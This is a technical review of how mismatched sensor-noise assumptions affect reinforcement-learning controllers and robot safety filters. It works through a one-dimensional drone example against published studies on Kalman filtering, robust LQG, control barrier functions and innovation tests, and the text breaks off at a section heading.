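When a drone moves steadily, smoothing with a 10% weight gives a height that is nine cycles out of date. The policy keeps correcting a deviation it has already removed, and overshoots. For the policy trained at R = 2, this outweighs the benefit of reducing the noise. With the simulated sensor, where R is 2, even the lighter smoothing raises that policy's variance from 2 to 2.4. The Kalman filter avoids the delay by including each action in its prediction, as Kong and Fresca's observer does.

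Lag matters most when the controller has to act in time with an oscillation. In another of Kong and Fresca's test cases, a controller rotates a cylinder in step with the vortices behind it. A low-pass filter delayed the sensor signal by 28 degrees of a cycle, and their control rule accounted for this delay. An engineer who added such a filter later would have to retune the rule. In their tests, the timing they had derived gave a 3.8% reduction in drag and lift, but a timing 83 degrees away gave a 1.0% increase.

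Filtered inputs can also differ from training inputs in ways that a linear example does not capture. Joshi and colleagues' high-noise policy seemed to depend on the noise that a filter removes. The true-state policy in the box-pushing study had instead been trained without estimation errors. When the camera was blocked throughout one episode, the policy turned the box sharply, the estimate got worse, and it left the permitted area. Training with the estimator raised success from 83% to 92%, even without the uncertainty input.

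### Training with access to the true state

Developers can use the simulator's true state in training, even if the deployed policy will not have it. State used this way is called privileged information. One method trains a teacher policy on true states, then trains a student policy to imitate the teacher's actions using only sensor readings.

For the linear drone, the teacher's action is −x, and a student that minimises the average squared difference from it learns −x̂, which is optimal by the separation principle. The student still cannot match the teacher's every action, because the readings do not determine x exactly.

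Imitation fails in the ceiling example. A teacher that receives the exact gap doesn't need a wide margin, so suppose it always stops 1 cm short. The student learns to rise until its estimated gap is 1 cm. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 4 cm, the student hits the ceiling in 40% of attempts. The teacher never demonstrates the 12.1 cm margin that the student needs. It also never demonstrates how to gather information, because it already has all of it. This may be one reason the imitating student in the box-pushing study succeeded in only 38% of attempts.

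Song and colleagues examine when this imitation gap is small. They measure the uncertainty about the true state that remains after the full history as one minus the probability of the most likely state. Their student draws a state from its belief and copies the teacher's action for that state. If total reward is scaled to between 0 and 1, this student loses at most twice the sum of the uncertainty over the episode.

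The gap between teacher and student depends on how random the system's motion is. Without gusts, a drone could average n readings to reduce the error variance to R/n, so the student's information would eventually be almost as good as the teacher's. With gusts of variance 1 and R = 20, the error variance never settles below 4. In experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added motor noise, and that training the teacher with extra motor noise could produce a better student. This fits the idea that such a teacher's actions vary more smoothly with the state, so confusing two similar states leads the student to a smaller error.

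Another method gives the true state only to the critic, the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward. The policy acts on readings from the start and is trained to choose actions that work well across all the states those readings could indicate. It can therefore learn to keep a margin that a teacher would never show. Lambrechts and colleagues prove that, for critics that are linear in a set of chosen features, access to the state removes the error terms caused by aliasing. The critic also needs the policy's memory, because the memory determines what the policy will do next. Giving the critic the state speeds up learning but doesn't change the best attainable policy. Lambrechts and colleagues list Swift among the systems that have benefited from this kind of training.

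A privileged critic does not protect against a mismatch between simulated and real sensor readings, because developers discard the critic after training and the remaining policy has adapted to the simulator's readings. The critic also doesn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that any signal that depends on the state still gives correct policy updates on average, and that well-chosen partial signals can match or outperform the full state.

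## How much noise should be assumed in training?

Developers have to choose values for the simulator's noise model, whatever the policy receives as input. They can measure the real sensor and copy its errors, vary the noise between training episodes, or train for the worst errors they consider possible. They can also deliberately use an inaccurate value because it produces a better controller.

### Measuring the sensor

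Engineers usually start with the sensor at rest. They fix the range finder above the floor, record its output for several minutes or hours, and calculate the variance of the readings. If the errors are white, this variance is R.

The Allan variance, a standard test for gyroscopes and clocks, shows whether they are. Engineers cut the record into blocks of n readings, average each block, and take half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages. White noise contributes R/n to the result. If the sensor also has a bias that wanders by a random step of variance q at every reading, this drift contributes about nq/3, because longer blocks give it more time to wander. The total is

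R/n + nq/3

which is smallest at n = √(3R/q). Suppose the range finder takes 100 readings a second, with R = 16 cm² and q = 0.0003 cm². The minimum is then at 400 readings, or four seconds, and averages over longer periods agree less well with each other. A developer can read both R and q off the curve and put them into the simulator as separate errors. A constant bias cancels in the differences, so finding it takes a known height to compare with.

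Measuring errors that depend on motion requires a comparison with a more accurate sensor. A motion-capture system can track the drone while the range finder records, as in the flights used to build Swift's noise model. Engineers can then plot the difference between the two records against height and speed. The two systems' clocks have to agree closely, because a difference of 10 milliseconds while the drone climbs at 2 metres per second adds a false error of 2 cm.

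The estimate of R does not have to be precise. An estimate from 50 independent readings is typically wrong by about 20%. In the one-dimensional example, an error of that size (assuming R = 2.4 when the real value is 2) raises the variance of the drone's position by only 0.3%, and an error of a factor of two in either direction raises it by less than 4%. The greater risk is that the sensor behaves differently in flight than it did on the bench.

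Measuring every sensor is also delicate and costly, according to Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (2023) in *Roll-Drop*. They add that robotics papers often give little detail about how researchers chose the noise, and no experiments showing that the policy needed it.

### Varying the noise level

Suppose developers don't know which of two range finders the drone will carry, so the simulator uses R = 2 in half of the training episodes and R = 20 in the other half. For any fixed gain K, the variance V of the drone's deviation rises linearly with R, so the average of V over the two sensors equals V at the average R, which is 11. Training a fixed rule u = −K y on the mixture therefore gives the same gain as training it at R = 11, about 0.26. V is then about 2.5 with the better sensor and 5.2 with the worse one, compared with 2 and 5 for controllers matched to each sensor. With the worse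 sensor, the drone exceeds its 6 cm limit in about 0.85% of cycles, compared with 0.7% for a matched controller and 3.4% for one trained only at R = 2.

This compromise loses little performance because the range is moderate. The average is taken over variances, so the noisiest episodes dominate it. If the simulator instead uses R = 2 in some episodes and R = 90 in others, the gain falls to 0.14 and the variance with the better sensor is 4.1, twice the attainable value.

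A policy with memory can do better by inferring which sensor it has. Under the fixed rule, the variance of the readings is V + R, which is 4.5 with the better sensor and 25 with the worse one. Ten readings are usually enough to tell the sensors apart. Comparing their average square with 9.4 identifies the wrong sensor about 3% of the time, if the readings are treated as independent. The policy can then switch to a gain of 0.5 for the better sensor or 0.2 for the worse one, which lowers the average variance over the two sensors from 3.9 towards 3.5.

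Training rewards a policy for estimating the noise level from earlier readings only if the simulator keeps that level constant for a whole episode. If the level changes at random with every reading, earlier readings don't help predict the size of the next error. The simulator should also vary the gusts. Otherwise the policy may learn that widely scattered readings always mean a poor sensor, and respond too weakly in rough air.

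### Dropout instead of a noise model

Campanaro and colleagues tried to avoid specifying sensor noise. Their method, Roll-Drop, uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. It applies dropout only while the simulated robot collects experience, not while the algorithm updates the policy. The dropout probability is the only number to tune.

Campanaro and colleagues trained a policy with PPO for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, using a dropout probability of 0.0001 per unit. The affected layer has 256 units, so one switches off about every 39 control steps, or 0.8 seconds. Training diverged at probabilities of 0.00025 and above. Each dropout changes the robot's action and therefore the states that follow, and they believe this teaches the policy to recover from dangerous positions.

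In simulated tests of Roll-Drop on mildly rough ground, each observation was multiplied by a random factor, which lay between 0.75 and 1.25 at a noise level of 25%. A run succeeded if the robot walked at least a metre without falling. Over 100 runs per noise level, Roll-Drop succeeded about 80% of the time at 25% noise, while the four alternatives succeeded less than 40% of the time. The alternatives were a policy trained without randomisation, one trained with random forces on the robot, and two that used dropout during the updates.

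None of the alternatives had trained on noisy observations, so the comparison does not show that Roll-Drop can replace a noise model. The test noise was also proportional to the reading, so a joint velocity of zero had no error, whereas a real sensor is noisy even when the joint is at rest.

The hardware trial by Campanaro and colleagues tested tolerance to a change in the robot's dynamics, not to sensor noise. They trained two policies with a joint stiffness setting of 20 and ran them on the real robot at 15, with a command to stand still. The Roll-Drop policy kept its balance, but the policy without randomisation could not stand.

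The linear example also suggests that dropout and sensor noise have different effects. Random errors in the drone's actions add to the gusts and raise Q, but with exact readings the best gain is still 1, so training with these errors would not prepare the drone for a noisy sensor. If Roll-Drop helps a walking robot with noisy readings, the benefit probably comes from practice at recovering, which the linear drone does not need.

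### Preparing for the worst reading

Some developers would rather limit the damage from the worst possible errors than do well on average. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s, a set B(s) contains the readings that the sensor could output, for example every height within 3 cm of the true one. An imaginary adversary picks from this set the reading ν(s) that most reduces the policy's total reward. The policy acts on ν(s), while the physics continues from the true state s.

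Ordinary decision processes always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither property is guaranteed when an adversary can alter the sensor readings. In a three-state example, the policy that is best with exact readings earns nothing because the adversary can make it choose the wrong action in every state, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. There may also be no single best policy among those that use only the current reading, since doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

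They also prove an upper bound on the reward that an adversary can take away. It equals a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed error can cause. The constant is

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest possible reward per step)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Total discounted reward can never exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if no allowed error changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

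The bound mainly serves to motivate a training penalty. Zhang and colleagues penalise policies whose actions differ between a state and nearby states in B(s). They report that the penalty made three standard algorithms much more robust to deliberate attacks on their observations, and improved performance in several environments even without an attack. Simply training on attacked observations was unstable or ineffective in most environments.

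An error of size ε changes the drone's action by Kε, so the penalty is proportional to K²ε², just as sensor noise in training penalises K². A smaller gain helps when errors cancel over time, but it does not protect the drone against the worst errors, because the adversary can choose errors that don't cancel. Suppose the errors can be up to 3 cm. With K = 1, the next deviation is the sensor error plus one gust, so the average squared deviation cannot exceed 3² + 1 = 10. With K = 0.2, the adversary can make every reading 3 cm too high. The drone then settles 3 cm too low, and its average squared deviation is 9 + 2.8 = 11.8. The best gain against the worst bounded errors is therefore 1, the same as for a perfect sensor.

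*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) points out that a smoothness penalty can also reduce performance, and that computing the worst errors exactly is intractable in general. Nie, Ji and colleagues instead build a network whose output scores cannot change by more than its input readings do. An error of up to ε can then lower the top action's score by at most ε and raise any other action's score by at most ε, so it cannot change the decision if the top action leads by more than 2ε. This works for a choice between separate actions, such as left and right, but not for a continuous thrust command.

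### Preparing for the worst distribution

A milder approach keeps the noise random but allows its distribution to differ from the one the designer expects. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes a linear system, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, as in the drone example. In the distributionally robust version, the designer specifies a nominal distribution and a radius around it, and the controller minimises its average cost under the worst distribution within that radius.

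*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) measures the radius with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square shift that turns one distribution into the other. For zero-mean Gaussian errors in a single sensor, this is the difference between the standard deviations. The distance between the error distributions of a range finder with R = 20 and one with R = 2 is therefore 4.47 − 1.41 = 3.06 cm.

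Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, use relative entropy instead. For the same kind of errors, it equals

½ (r − 1 − ln r)

where r is the actual variance divided by the nominal one. It depends on proportions, so going from R = 2 to R = 20 counts the same as going from 200 to 2,000. A designer can't use it with a nominal sensor that is exact, because any noisy sensor is then infinitely far away.

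Both papers prove that the best controller is still linear, even though the worst distribution could have almost any shape. The proofs bound the problem above and below with two simpler ones.

1. Restrict the controller to linear rules, and let the adversary use any distribution whose covariance is close enough to the nominal one. This can only raise the cost. The average cost of a linear rule depends on the noise only through its covariance, so the shape of the distribution no longer matters.
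2. Restrict the adversary to Gaussian distributions, and let the controller use any rule. This can only lower the cost. Against Gaussian noise the best rule is linear, with a Kalman filter.

Both problems involve the same linear rules and the same covariances. They differ only in whether the controller or the adversary's covariances are chosen first, and a minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference. The two problems therefore have equal costs. The original problem's cost lies between them, so it must be the same, and the original problem must have a linear solution. The robust controller is an ordinary LQG controller designed for the worst covariances in the set.

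For the drone, robust design is therefore a systematic way to overstate noise. If only the sensor is uncertain, with a nominal R of 2 and a Wasserstein radius of 3.06 cm, the worst case is R = 20 and the robust gain is 0.2. If the gusts are also uncertain, with the same radius, their worst-case variance is 16.5 and the gain rises to 0.58, because it depends on the ratio of R to Q.

| Noise assumed in design | Gain K | Variance of x if the real R is 2 | Variance of x if the real R is 20 |
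|---|---|---|---|
| R = 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| R = 2 or 20, equally often | 0.26 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| R = 2 or 90, equally often | 0.14 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Worst sensor within 3.06 cm | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worst sensor and worst gusts within 3.06 cm | 0.58 | 2.0 | 9.5 |

With real gusts of variance 1 and the noisier sensor, the controller in the last row does worse than one with no robustness. Its guarantee still holds, because it only bounds the variance below about 28, the value when the sensor and gusts are both at their worst. Equal relative-entropy radii would multiply both variances by the same factor and leave the gain at 0.5. A designer who is mainly unsure about the sensor should therefore give the sensor a larger radius than the gusts.

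In multidimensional systems, the worst-case covariances can change the controller even when the radii are equal. Fochesato and colleagues tested such a system in 5,000 simulated runs, with noise distributions drawn at random from the allowed sets. The robust controller's average cost was 0.629, about 5% below the standard controller's 0.659. The difference is roughly two standard errors if the two sets of runs were independent.

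The designer must also decide how to spread the uncertainty over time. Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, argue against a single budget for the whole task. In their example, an aircraft controller has to prepare for a gust far stronger than is realistic, because the adversary assumed in the design may use the entire budget at one moment. The same problem would arise with sensor noise. With a relative-entropy budget of 0.1 for each of 50 readings, the variance of any reading can be at most about 1.8 times nominal. If the adversary can pool the budget, it can raise one reading's variance to 13.6 times nominal. Falconi and colleagues prove their results for disturbances to a system whose state the controller knows exactly, and Fochesato and colleagues extend the separate budgets to sensor noise.

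Both output-feedback papers assume that errors have zero mean and are independent across time steps, whatever their distribution. The set excludes constant bias and slow drift, so a large radius does not prepare the controller for them.

### The price of robustness

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate how much this kind of caution can cost. Their designer has N recorded samples of the noise over a whole run and guards against every zero-mean distribution within a Wasserstein radius ρ of them. They compare the result with an ideal controller designed for the true distribution. If ρ is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution, the robust controller's excess cost is at most proportional to

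ρ(2β + ρ)

where β is the largest standard deviation of the recorded noise in any direction. For a small radius the bound grows in proportion to ρ, and for a large one it grows with ρ². If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the limit on the excess is about 4% at ρ = 0.01 and 42% at ρ = 0.1.

Collecting enough data for the guarantee is much harder. The required number of samples grows as 1/εᵈ, where ε is the acceptable excess cost and d is the number of random values in a run. Even in Martin and Belgioioso's five-step simulation, halving ε would take more than 10,000 times as many samples. They acknowledge that this requirement is probably far too strict, because the cost bound held in their simulation with many fewer samples.

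In the simulation, a small radius lowered the true cost when there were 50 or 100 samples, because a controller fitted exactly to a few samples also fits their random variation. With many more samples, any radius only raised the cost. The samples in this test came from the true noise distribution, which was Gaussian. A developer whose bench data differ systematically from flight data would also need a radius to cover that difference, however many samples there were.

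### Misstating the noise on purpose

The noise settings also affect how well a controller tolerates errors in its model of the motion. If the standard continuous-time linear-quadratic controller knows the state exactly, it remains stable when the motors are more than half as strong as assumed, with no upper limit. John Doyle's 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that no such margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimates the state. Taşkesen et al. and Falconi et al. both trace later work on robust control to this result.

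Doyle proved it with a system of two quantities:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

The prime denotes a rate of change, and m is the ratio of the motor's real strength to its modelled strength, so the designer assumes m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². As q and the intensity of the disturbance w increase, the range of m for which the system is stable shrinks towards 1 from both sides. With both set to 60 and sensor noise of intensity 1, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor is just over 1% stronger than assumed. By comparison, the one-dimensional drone with a gain of 0.5 would remain stable with motors almost four times as strong as assumed.

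A year later, Doyle and Gunter Stein published a remedy now known as loop transfer recovery. The designer adds fictitious noise to the filter's model at the point where the motor acts. The filter then gives less weight to its prediction of what the motor did and more to the sensor readings, so errors in the motor model do less harm. The effect on Doyle's system can be calculated exactly.

| Intensity of fictitious noise | Motor strengths for which the system is stable | Cost with the real noise and m = 1 |
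|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% to 101% | 8,000 |
| 100 | 74% to 109% | 13,100 |
| 1,000 | 56% to 124% | 27,100 |

The drawback of the wider margins is that the controller passes on more of the sensor's noise. The fictitious noise also widens the margins only if it enters in the right place. Raising the assumed intensity of w, which affects both quantities, from 60 to 320 instead shrinks the upper margin from 1% to 0.5%. In systems that first respond to a command in the wrong direction, the method can recover only part of the margin.

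An engineer who finds a filter with an implausibly large Q should therefore ask why it is so large before correcting it. Replacing Q with the measured value could improve the estimates but make the whole system less stable.

### Matched or wide noise models

A matched noise model makes sense when developers have measured the sensor under realistic conditions and expect it to stay the same. It gives the best attainable performance, and developers can compare its predictions directly with flight results. It also avoids unnecessary noise, which can stop a neural network from learning the task.

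Training on a wide range of sensor noise is better when the sensor varies between units, degrades with age or has been measured only briefly. It is also safer when the system operates near a limit, because a policy trained on too little noise breaks the limit far more often than its training results predict. If the policy has no memory, however, including noisier sensors in training makes it perform somewhat worse on good ones.

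If the drone's R could be either 2 or 20, a gain of 0.32 would give the smallest percentage loss in the worse of the two cases. The variance would then be 2.25 or 5.6, about 13% above the best attainable in each case. This gain corresponds to assuming R = 6.8, which is close to the geometric mean of 2 and 20 and well below the average of 11 that random sampling produces. Developers who randomise the noise can get the same gain by using R = 2 in about 73% of episodes and R = 20 in the rest.

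## Does a safety filter still protect when the state is known less well than assumed?

Choosing the training noise well makes dangerous actions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so developers can add a safety filter to override them. If the filter uses the same state estimate as the policy, a single sensor mismatch can cause errors in both.

### How a control barrier function works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

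rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe region h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all. Among the actions that meet this condition, the safety filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice.

Suppose a drone must not cross a line in front of a crowd. Let h = d, where d is the drone's distance from the line, counted as negative once the drone has crossed. If the drone approaches at speed s, h falls at the rate s, so with α = 1 per second the condition is s ≤ d. When the drone is 4 m from the line, the safety filter leaves a 3 m/s command unchanged and reduces a 5 m/s command to 4 m/s.

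The proof of safety is that if h never falls faster than αh, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The proof uses the true distance d, but the safety filter has only an estimate, d + e. It therefore enforces s ≤ d + e, and the drone may keep advancing until d = −e. If the estimate is 0.4 m too long, the drone can end up 0.4 m over the line.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, demonstrated this with a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that had to stop before a 2 m mark. In simulation, they made the estimated position lag 0.4 m behind the true one and drove the vehicle forward at 1 m/s. With an ordinary safety filter, the vehicle crossed the mark after 3 seconds while the estimate stayed within the limit. A real Segway that estimated its position with a camera crossed the mark after 6.7 seconds, while its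 estimate also stayed within the limit.

### How much a margin protects

The simplest remedy is to add a margin, for example 1.5 m. The drone's limit becomes s ≤ (estimated distance − 1.5), so the drone stops advancing when the estimate reaches 1.5 m. If the designer assumed that the estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margin is three standard deviations. Under that assumption, the chance that the drone is already over the line when the estimate is 1.5 m is 0.13%.

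If the real standard deviation is 1 m, the same margin covers only 1.5 standard deviations and the chance is 6.7%, about 50 times higher. If the noise is as assumed but the estimate is 0.5 m too long on average, only 1 m of the margin remains, which is two standard deviations, and the chance is 2.3%. A designer who takes the standard deviation from a Kalman filter with a wrong R will make this kind of mistake.

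The cumulative risk of crossing the line grows each time the drone returns to the margin. If the drone has a chance p of being over the line at each check, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one crossing in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Error in the estimate | One check | 10 independent checks | 100 independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, as assumed | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
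| 0.5 m, plus a bias of 0.5 m | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 1 m | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |

Estimation errors are plausibly independent between separate flights, but they are correlated between successive checks during one approach. If every error lasted for exactly ten checks, 100 checks would contain only ten independent errors. With the assumed noise, the chance of a crossing would then be 1.3% instead of 13%. The average number of checks with the drone over the line would still be 0.135 per 100, so crossings would be rarer but longer. A designer who doesn't know the correlation can use n × p as an upper limit on the chance of a crossing, since it holds however the errors depend on each other, as long as p is correct.

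### Guarantees for bounded errors

A measurement-robust control barrier function replaces the hand-chosen margin with a calculated one. The designer supplies a bound ε on the size of the estimation error. The safety filter then permits only actions that meet the original condition at every state within ε of the estimate. To avoid checking all those states, it subtracts the largest possible change in the condition, calculated from limits on how quickly each term can change with the state. Cosner and colleagues prove that the true state then stays in the safe region, provided the bound holds and a suitable controller exists.

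For the drone, the calculation gives s ≤ (estimated distance − ε), so the margin is fixed and equal to the error bound. In more complex systems, the effect of an action also depends on the state, so the condition subtracts a further amount that grows with the size of the action. With ε set to 0.4 m, this kind of safety filter kept the Segway behind the mark in simulation and on hardware. The simulated error was exactly 0.4 m, and for the hardware Cosner and colleagues chose the bound after measuring the camera's errors against more accurate position data. Their tests therefore show that the method works with a correct bound, but not what happens when the bound is wrong.

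If the estimation error exceeds the assumed bound, the theorem no longer applies. For the drone, an error of 2 m with a bound of 1.5 m means crossing the line by at most 0.5 m. Other systems can fail much worse. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) describes a simulated system with one state variable, x, that had to stay between −1 and 1 but started slightly outside, at 1.3. Once the estimation error exceeded a certain size, x grew without limit under the measurement-robust controller.

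Their alternative, the robust control barrier function, doesn't need an error bound to design the controller. It treats an error in the estimate as an error in the action, since a controller with the wrong state chooses the wrong action. The harm this can do to h is at most the size of the action error times y, where y measures how strongly actions affect h. The safety filter therefore requires h to do better than the ordinary condition by

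γ₁y + γ₂y²

The first term cancels action errors up to γ₁, so the system still stays in the original safe region. Larger errors may take it outside that region, but the second term limits how far. With γ₁ = γ₂ = α = 1, an action error of 1.4 lets h fall to −0.04 at worst.

The designer still has to choose γ₁ and γ₂. For the drone, y is always 1, so the extra requirement is a fixed margin of (γ₁ + γ₂)/α. The designer also still needs an error bound to work out which region the guarantee covers. Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always help, because they can make the controller react so sharply to small changes in the estimate that it tolerates less error.

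### Guarantees for random errors

Gaussian errors have no maximum, so no finite bound on them always holds. Stochastic barrier functions instead limit the probability of leaving the safe region within a given time. Cosner and colleagues cite work by Clark (2019) and by Nilsson and Ames (2020) as examples of this approach.

The drone shows how such a guarantee depends on the noise model. Suppose the safety filter acts on raw readings ten times a second, each with a new independent error v of variance R, while the policy always pushes towards the line. The safety filter then sets the speed, and the drone's deviation z from the 1.5 m margin follows

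z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) − 0.1 v(t)

Let B = z²/1.5², which is at least 1 whenever the drone is over the line. On average, B rises by at most 0.01R/2.25 per step. By a standard result in probability, if B starts at zero and is never negative, its chance of reaching 1 within N steps is at most N times this rise. If R is 0.25 m², as the designer assumed, the chance of a crossing in 10 seconds is at most 11%. If the real R is 1 m², the same proof shows only that the chance is at most 44%, so the designer's 11% guarantee is no longer valid.

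Both limits are very loose. Even at R = 1 m², the standard deviation of z is only 0.23 m, because the drone moves too slowly to follow errors that change ten times a second. But an error that stays constant during the approach shifts the drone by the full size of the error. If the standard deviation of that error across flights is 1 m, the chance of a crossing is again 6.7%. The proof assumes independent errors with zero mean, so it doesn't cover this more dangerous case.

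### The price of a wide margin

If the real standard deviation is 1 m, the margin must be 3 m to bring the chance back to 0.13%. The drone can then no longer photograph anything from 2 m away, and its permitted speed at an estimated distance of 4 m drops from 2.5 to 1 m/s.

Nanayakkara and colleagues measured a similar loss of performance in a simulated robot that had to follow a path through a corridor, where parts of the path lay outside the walls. They shifted the position estimate so that the robot always appeared further from the walls than it was. An ordinary safety filter failed with shifts as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot tolerated larger shifts, but with a shift of 0.1 it stayed near the centre of the corridor and barely followed the path.

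A margin can also be so wide that no action satisfies the condition. Suppose the drone flies between two lines 2.5 m apart, with a margin of 1.5 m from each. In the middle it is 1.25 m from both, so it would have to move away from each line at 0.25 m/s or more, which is impossible because the lines are on opposite sides. A large error can have the same effect near a single obstacle. If a robot can't tell whether a pole is slightly to its left or to its right, steering either way might bring it closer. So a system that has an ordinary function may not have a measurement-robust one. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their version exists whenever an ordinary one does, but only if the motors have no limits.

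Motor limits can prevent a drone from complying immediately when its position estimate jumps. If a new position fix shortens the estimated distance from 4 m to 3 m, the permitted speed drops instantly from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s, but a drone that can brake at 4 m/s² needs a quarter of a second to slow down that much. Cosner and colleagues address such limits by simulating a backup manoeuvre one second ahead and permitting only actions that keep that manoeuvre available. The extra terms for measurement error can still rule out every action.

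The usual fallback is a slack variable, which lets the safety filter break a condition by as little as possible. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) uses slack variables because its spacecraft has nine safety constraints, on quantities such as speed, temperature and power, which may conflict. The filter then always produces an action, but the safety proof no longer covers the constraints it relaxes.

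### What published tests cover

Tests of safety filters on trained policies often leave out sensor noise. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), a simulated spacecraft has to dock with another and observes its exact state. The safety filter enforces a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between the two spacecraft. A 10 m error in the distance would change this limit by only about 2 cm/s, whereas an error in the measured speed would shift the comparison with the limit by its full amount. The study can't show how either error would affect safety.

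In *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking*, Arora, El-Hariry and Olivares-Mendez (2025) trained policies with sensor noise but no safety filter. The policies controlled Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot, as it docked inside a simulated International Space Station. Training added uniform noise of up to 3 cm to each component of the robot's position error, more than the 2 cm accuracy required for a successful docking. The best policy docked stably in 99.3% of simulated attempts. The experiment compared propeller models and used the same noise in every training run, so the results don't show how the noise affected performance.

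None of these studies designed a safety filter for one level of random sensor noise and tested it at another. The corridor simulations by Nanayakkara and colleagues come closest, since they kept each filter fixed and varied the estimation error. The errors were deliberately misleading offsets rather than random noise, so the test is severe but gives no failure rate for a real sensor.

### Policies that rely on the safety filter

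A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. When the policy selects a dangerous action, the filter substitutes a safe one, and the simulator returns the reward for the substitute. In the simplest setup Hamilton and colleagues tested, the learning algorithm credits that reward to the action the policy originally selected. Training therefore does not penalize dangerous choices or teach the policy to avoid them.

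Hamilton and colleagues looked for this reliance by testing the trained policies with the safety filter on and off. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did the same in *CBF-RL* for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Both groups also tried penalizing the policy during training when the safety filter intervened.

| Task | Training with the safety filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
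|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation | No penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation | Penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The docking rows are for PPO and one type of safety filter. Even with the same training method, whether a policy came to rely on the filter also varied with the random seed. In the navigation task, a policy trained with neither a safety filter nor a penalty succeeded in 51.4% of tests. A policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than that when tested without the filter.

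Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, accept the policy's reliance on its safety filter in exchange for better performance. They trained a simulated drone to fly a vertical loop that extended above a 3 m ceiling, with the filter as the policy's last layer. The drone never broke the limit with the layer in place, but broke it in every test after they removed it. Adding the layer only after training was just as safe but made tracking 41 to 45% worse. The safety proof assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics and a policy that acts on the true state.

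A sensor mismatch is more dangerous when the policy relies on the safety filter, because the drone then reaches the filter's margin more often. If the real error is 1 m and the margin is 1.5 m, a drone that usually keeps its distance and reaches the margin on five independent occasions has a 29% chance of crossing the line. A drone that relies on the filter to brake and reaches the margin 100 times is almost certain to cross it.

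Yang and colleagues give uncertain state estimates as a reason to deploy a robot without a safety filter. They trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then removed the filter and had the robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs. In their navigation tests with the filter off, random disturbances to the robot's motion lowered the success rate of the policy trained this way only from 92.7% to 91.7%. They did not vary the sensor noise, so their tests don't show whether such a policy handles a worse sensor better than a safety filter does.

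## How do measurement statistics reveal the mismatch?

Engineers can check for a mismatch using ordinary flight logs, without knowing the drone's true height. They compare the Kalman filter's innovations, the differences between readings and predictions, with the spread the filter computes for them. A plain Kalman filter doesn't make this comparison itself.

### Innovations when the model is right

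If the motion and noise models are both correct, the innovations average zero, are uncorrelated over time, and have variance P + R, where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement noise.

The first two properties hold because the filter's prediction already uses all the information in earlier readings about the next one. If a positive innovation tended to precede another positive one, an engineer could improve the filter by raising its prediction a little after each positive innovation, so the original predictions wouldn't have been the best possible. Likewise, if the innovations had a nonzero average, the engineer could improve the predictions by adding that average to each one.

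In the one-dimensional example, the prediction is always zero and the innovation is the reading itself. If x has a real variance of V, the covariance between neighbouring innovations is

C1 = (1 − K)V − KR

The first term comes from the part of the deviation that the controller leaves uncorrected, because that part appears in both readings. The second term arises because the controller also responds to the sensor's error, and this response pushes the next reading in the opposite direction. With the right gain, V equals P and K equals P/(P + R), so the two terms cancel.

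In *Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015), Wieczorek, Hofer and colleagues used these properties to check a filter that estimated the motion of a microscopic oscillator from laser light. They measured the model's parameters independently, then fine-tuned them using the innovations. The final filter's innovations closely matched the predicted statistics, partly because they had tuned the parameters to produce that match.

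### Three tests on the innovations

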